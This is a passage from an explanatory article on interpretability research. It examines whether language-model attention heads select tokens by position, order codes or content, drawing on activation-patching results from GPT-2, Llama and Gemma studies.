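where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. All six measured values are slightly above the formula's, by 0.28 on average, so the model also seems to have a small preference for "Mary" that doesn't come from either signal.

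The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing only the position information in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of changing it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name had less than 8%. So the circuit first matches content to detect that "John" occurs twice, but it mostly passes on position information.

### Token position or order?

The place can't be an absolute token position. When Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer beginning, the lead hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). A longer beginning changes neither the distance between the two occurrences of "John" nor the order of the names, so the result doesn't show which of them matters. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to represent the distance. Inserting words between the first clause and the second "John" would test this, because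 it would change the distance but not the order.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the signal as an instruction not to attend to the first or the second name, which identifies a name by its order. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, give more direct evidence for this. They split the OV matrix of each S-inhibition head into 64 parts, each writing in a single direction, and found that one or two parts carried most of the signal to a name mover head, L9H9. They replaced the output of one S-inhibition head, L8H10, with a vector along one of these directions. Scaling the vector one way made L9H9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second. The vector came from the model's weights, not the sentence, so it couldn't have identified either name.

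Patching only these directions between pairs of sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases. Removing 100% would mean that the model had no preference on average, so the directions account for the preference for one name, but patching them doesn't reliably reverse it.

Merullo and colleagues also tested longer lists. Their prompts named several objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and left the model to supply the missing one. With a single direction, they could make L9H9 attend to the first or last object but not to those in between. They could make it attend to the others too by using three directions, and each object's place in the list had its own region of the three-dimensional space. At around 9 or 10 objects, the regions became small and started to break up.

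The researchers then set the three directions according to the place of the right answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and with eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This result shows that later heads can use the order code, but not how well the model computes it by itself, because the researchers supplied the right place. It also suggests that GPT-2 small fails on long lists partly because it has too little room to keep the places apart.

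### Induction by stored position

Induction heads usually match a token that a previous-token head has copied one place forward, but they can also match a position. Elhage and colleagues mention this second algorithm, which is available to models that keep position vectors in the residual stream. In "cats eat fish . cats", one head attends from the second "cats" to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head's query turns this into 2 and matches the key at "eat", which contains the vector for position 2. This is sometimes called pointer arithmetic, because the model computes with a token's location instead of the token itself.

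The two versions attend to the same token. Swapping "eat" and "fish" in the text doesn't distinguish them, because both would still attend to position 2. Removing the previous-token head's output at position 2 would distinguish them, because only the usual mechanism depends on it.

GPT-2 small adds position vectors to its embeddings, so it could use either algorithm. In the task with Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found two previous-token heads that affected the keys of the induction heads. They found no head that significantly affected the queries, which the second algorithm would act on. They also suspected that the duplicate token heads copy the position of the first "John", but didn't check the OV matrices to confirm this.

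RoPE puts no position vectors into the residual stream, but a model can still build them. An early head could write a position tag, a vector that depends on a token's position and not on its identity. Later heads could then match the tag like any other content. One way to look for heads that write such tags is to compare a head's output with its average output for the same kinds of token. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) ranked heads by this difference and found positional heads, along with heads that track content and heads already known for learning from the prompt.

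A large difference isn't enough to identify a position tag, because a head that copies an unusual name would also produce a large difference. To write an absolute position tag, a head would have to write nearly the same vector for different tokens at the same position, and a different vector for the same token when extra text before it moves it to a later position.

### Lookbacks

In large models, order codes can connect a question to its answer through several steps. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

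They propose that the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID that marks it as the first or second of its type. The model then answers using a mechanism they call a lookback, in which it copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored next to the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs the payload. The pointer forms a query, the address forms a matching key, and the head copies the payload.

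The story needs two lookbacks. In the first, the IDs for Carla and the cup are the pointers, and the ID "second drink" is the payload. In the second, "second drink" becomes the pointer, and the word "coffee" is the payload. An induction head needs only the address copy, because the later occurrence of the token supplies the query directly.

To test for the second lookback in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Prakash and colleagues used another story in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea. They copied the vector at the last token of this story's prompt into the original run. If the vector already contained the answer, the model would output "tea". If it contained only the pointer "first drink", the model would look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is not the right answer for either story.

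Patching between layers 34 and 52 gave "beer", and patching after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. So the model seems to have only a reference to the word at first, and to fetch the word itself between layers 52 and 56. The "beer" result is hard to explain if the vector contains the identity of Carla or of tea, because neither would lead to "beer".

The patch doesn't fully separate order from token position, since the first drink is at nearly the same token position in both stories. A longer introduction in one story would separate the two. The stories also contain only two drinks, and order codes work less well in longer lists.

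### Three ways to find an item

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups, where a group is a set of items that belong together, such as a person and a food. They compared three accounts of how a model finds the answer:

- On the positional account, the model works out which group the question is about and retrieves the answer from the group in that place.
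- On the lexical account, it uses the item named in the question to find the item that goes with it.
- On the reflexive account, it first obtains a pointer to the answer itself, then uses the pointer to retrieve it.

The causal mask makes something like the reflexive account necessary. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", because "tea" comes later. So when the question is "Who loves tea?", a head can't select "Tim" by matching "tea". But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer to "Tim", which the model can copy to the end of the question and use there.

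A single patch can make the three accounts predict different answers. The researchers ran the model on two prompts:

| Group | Original prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

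They then took the vector at the last token of the other prompt and inserted it into the original run. If the vector contains the position of Ann's group, which is second, the model should answer "jam", the second food in the original list. If it contains "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original prompt. If it contains a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

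With lists of 20 groups, the positional account predicted the answer well when the patched place was near the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it predicted only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the predicted one, so the model still represented the place approximately. The drop in the middle was larger for longer lists, which explains why earlier studies with two or three groups had found the positional account sufficient.

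The other two mechanisms compensated, and which one mattered more depended on the answer's position in its group. In groups of three items, the reflexive mechanism was more important when the answer came first, and the lexical one when the answer came last. When the answer came in the middle, the model used both.

The pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine models on two tasks, and tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on all ten tasks. The results also held when the wording of each group varied at random.

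### Is the pointer just the answer?

The model might also answer "pie" because the vector from the other prompt already contains the finished answer, in which case the model wouldn't need to find "pie" in the original list. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the other prompt so that its answer was a word missing from the original prompt, such as "cod". Patching at the last layer before retrieval no longer made the model give the other prompt's answer, but patching one layer later did. The model could therefore output a missing word once it had retrieved that word, so the earlier vector must have contained something that works only if the item is in the list.

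That something seems to depend on the item's identity. In the example, "pie" is in the second group of one list and the third group of the other, and it belongs to a different person in each, so neither its position nor the person paired with it would lead to it in both lists. The lexical mechanism also selects by content, because it finds "Ann" wherever the name appears. Only the positional mechanism matches a code for order.

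The researchers also blocked attention between certain tokens in Gemma 2 2B to see where these codes come from. When the answer came first in its group, they stopped the token named in the question from attending, in layers 8 to 12, to its earlier occurrence in the list or to the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6%, which fits the reflexive account, since the pointer is stored at those positions. When the answer came in the middle, the model was still 90% accurate with the question's token blocked from attending to any item in the list. This fits the lexical account, which needs only the word in the question.

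### A model of the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive accounts predict. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other terms adds weight to a single group, and the amount also depends on the place.

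They fitted the formula to the patched behaviour of Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, genres and instruments, then compared its predictions with new combinations of the three groups. The scores measure the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
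| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, all weight on one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula's reported 95% agreement is based on probabilities averaged over 150 patches for each combination, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. Assigning equal probability to every group already scores about 0.5. Still, each term is needed for at least some questions, and putting all the positional weight on one group lowers the full formula's score to about 0.85.

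When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional one slightly stronger. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional information was almost gone for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

All the main patches replaced the whole vector at the last token, so they show what information the model has there but not which heads use it. One head could respond to all three codes, since its score is a sum of matches, or separate heads could each respond to one. Patching one head's query at a time, with the same prompt pairs, would show whether that head's attention moves to "jam", "ale" or "pie".

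### The head's inputs or the whole path

Whether a head that matches "second food" selects by content depends on how much of the computation the description covers. The description could cover only the queries and keys the head receives, or the whole path from the text to the attention weights, including the earlier layers that wrote "second" into the keys.

Take a list in which "peach" is second and "drum" is third, and a question that asks for the fruit. One head has a query for "second item", which earlier layers worked out from the question. Another has a query for "fruit", like the filter heads in Llama. The two heads respond differently to only one of three changes:

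| Change | Head with a query for "second item" | Head with a query for "fruit" |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the keys of "peach" and "drum" | Follows the key from "peach" | Follows the key from "peach" |
| Swap the words in the text but keep the old query | Attends to "drum" | Attends to "peach" |
| Swap the words in the text and recompute the query | Attends to "peach" | Attends to "peach" |

The first change tests the head's immediate inputs, and by this standard both heads select by content. The formal definitions of positional and symbolic behaviour use the same standard. It helps show whether RoPE's rotation determines where a head attends, but it can classify too many heads as selecting by content. In GPT-2, position enters only through the residual stream, so moving a key vector without changing it never changes its score. Every head in GPT-2 therefore counts as selecting by content,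 including the previous-token heads.

The second change tests the path from the text to the keys, and it distinguishes the two heads. After the swap, earlier layers mark "drum" as the second item, so the head with the order code attends to the wrong word. The third change also covers the path from the question. Earlier layers then update the query to "third item", so any model that answers correctly appears to select by content. A path-level description therefore has to specify which parts of the path stay fixed.

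Whether a head counts as semantic, meaning that it selects a token for its meaning, can depend on which standard we use. If only the immediate inputs count, a head can pass the content test without being semantic, because the content it matches may be "second" rather than "fruit". If the path counts, the model may have compared meanings even though this head did not. An earlier head matched "peach" with "fruit", and the later head only looked up the result.

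When the question comes before the list, Llama flags the matching items as it reads them. Selection by these flags is an intermediate case. A head that looks up a flag doesn't compare meanings either, but its selection depends on meaning more directly than selection by an order code does. If we swap "peach" and "drum" and let the model read the list again, it flags "peach" in its new place, and the same query still finds it.

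The name mover heads don't fit neatly into selection by content or selection by position. Judged by their immediate inputs, they select by content. But if the names were rearranged while the steering signal stayed fixed, the heads would mostly select by the order of the names, because the position signal is stronger than the token signal. The token signal would still bias them towards "Mary".

The heads that pick answers in multiple-choice questions may also match position rather than meaning, since the QK-score would include any order code like the one suspected in Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. One could test the select-and-copy heads in LLaMA by keeping the query from one version of a question and shuffling the options. A head that matches the answer's meaning would attend to the correct option in its new position, while a head that matches position would attend to whichever option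 had taken the correct option's original place.
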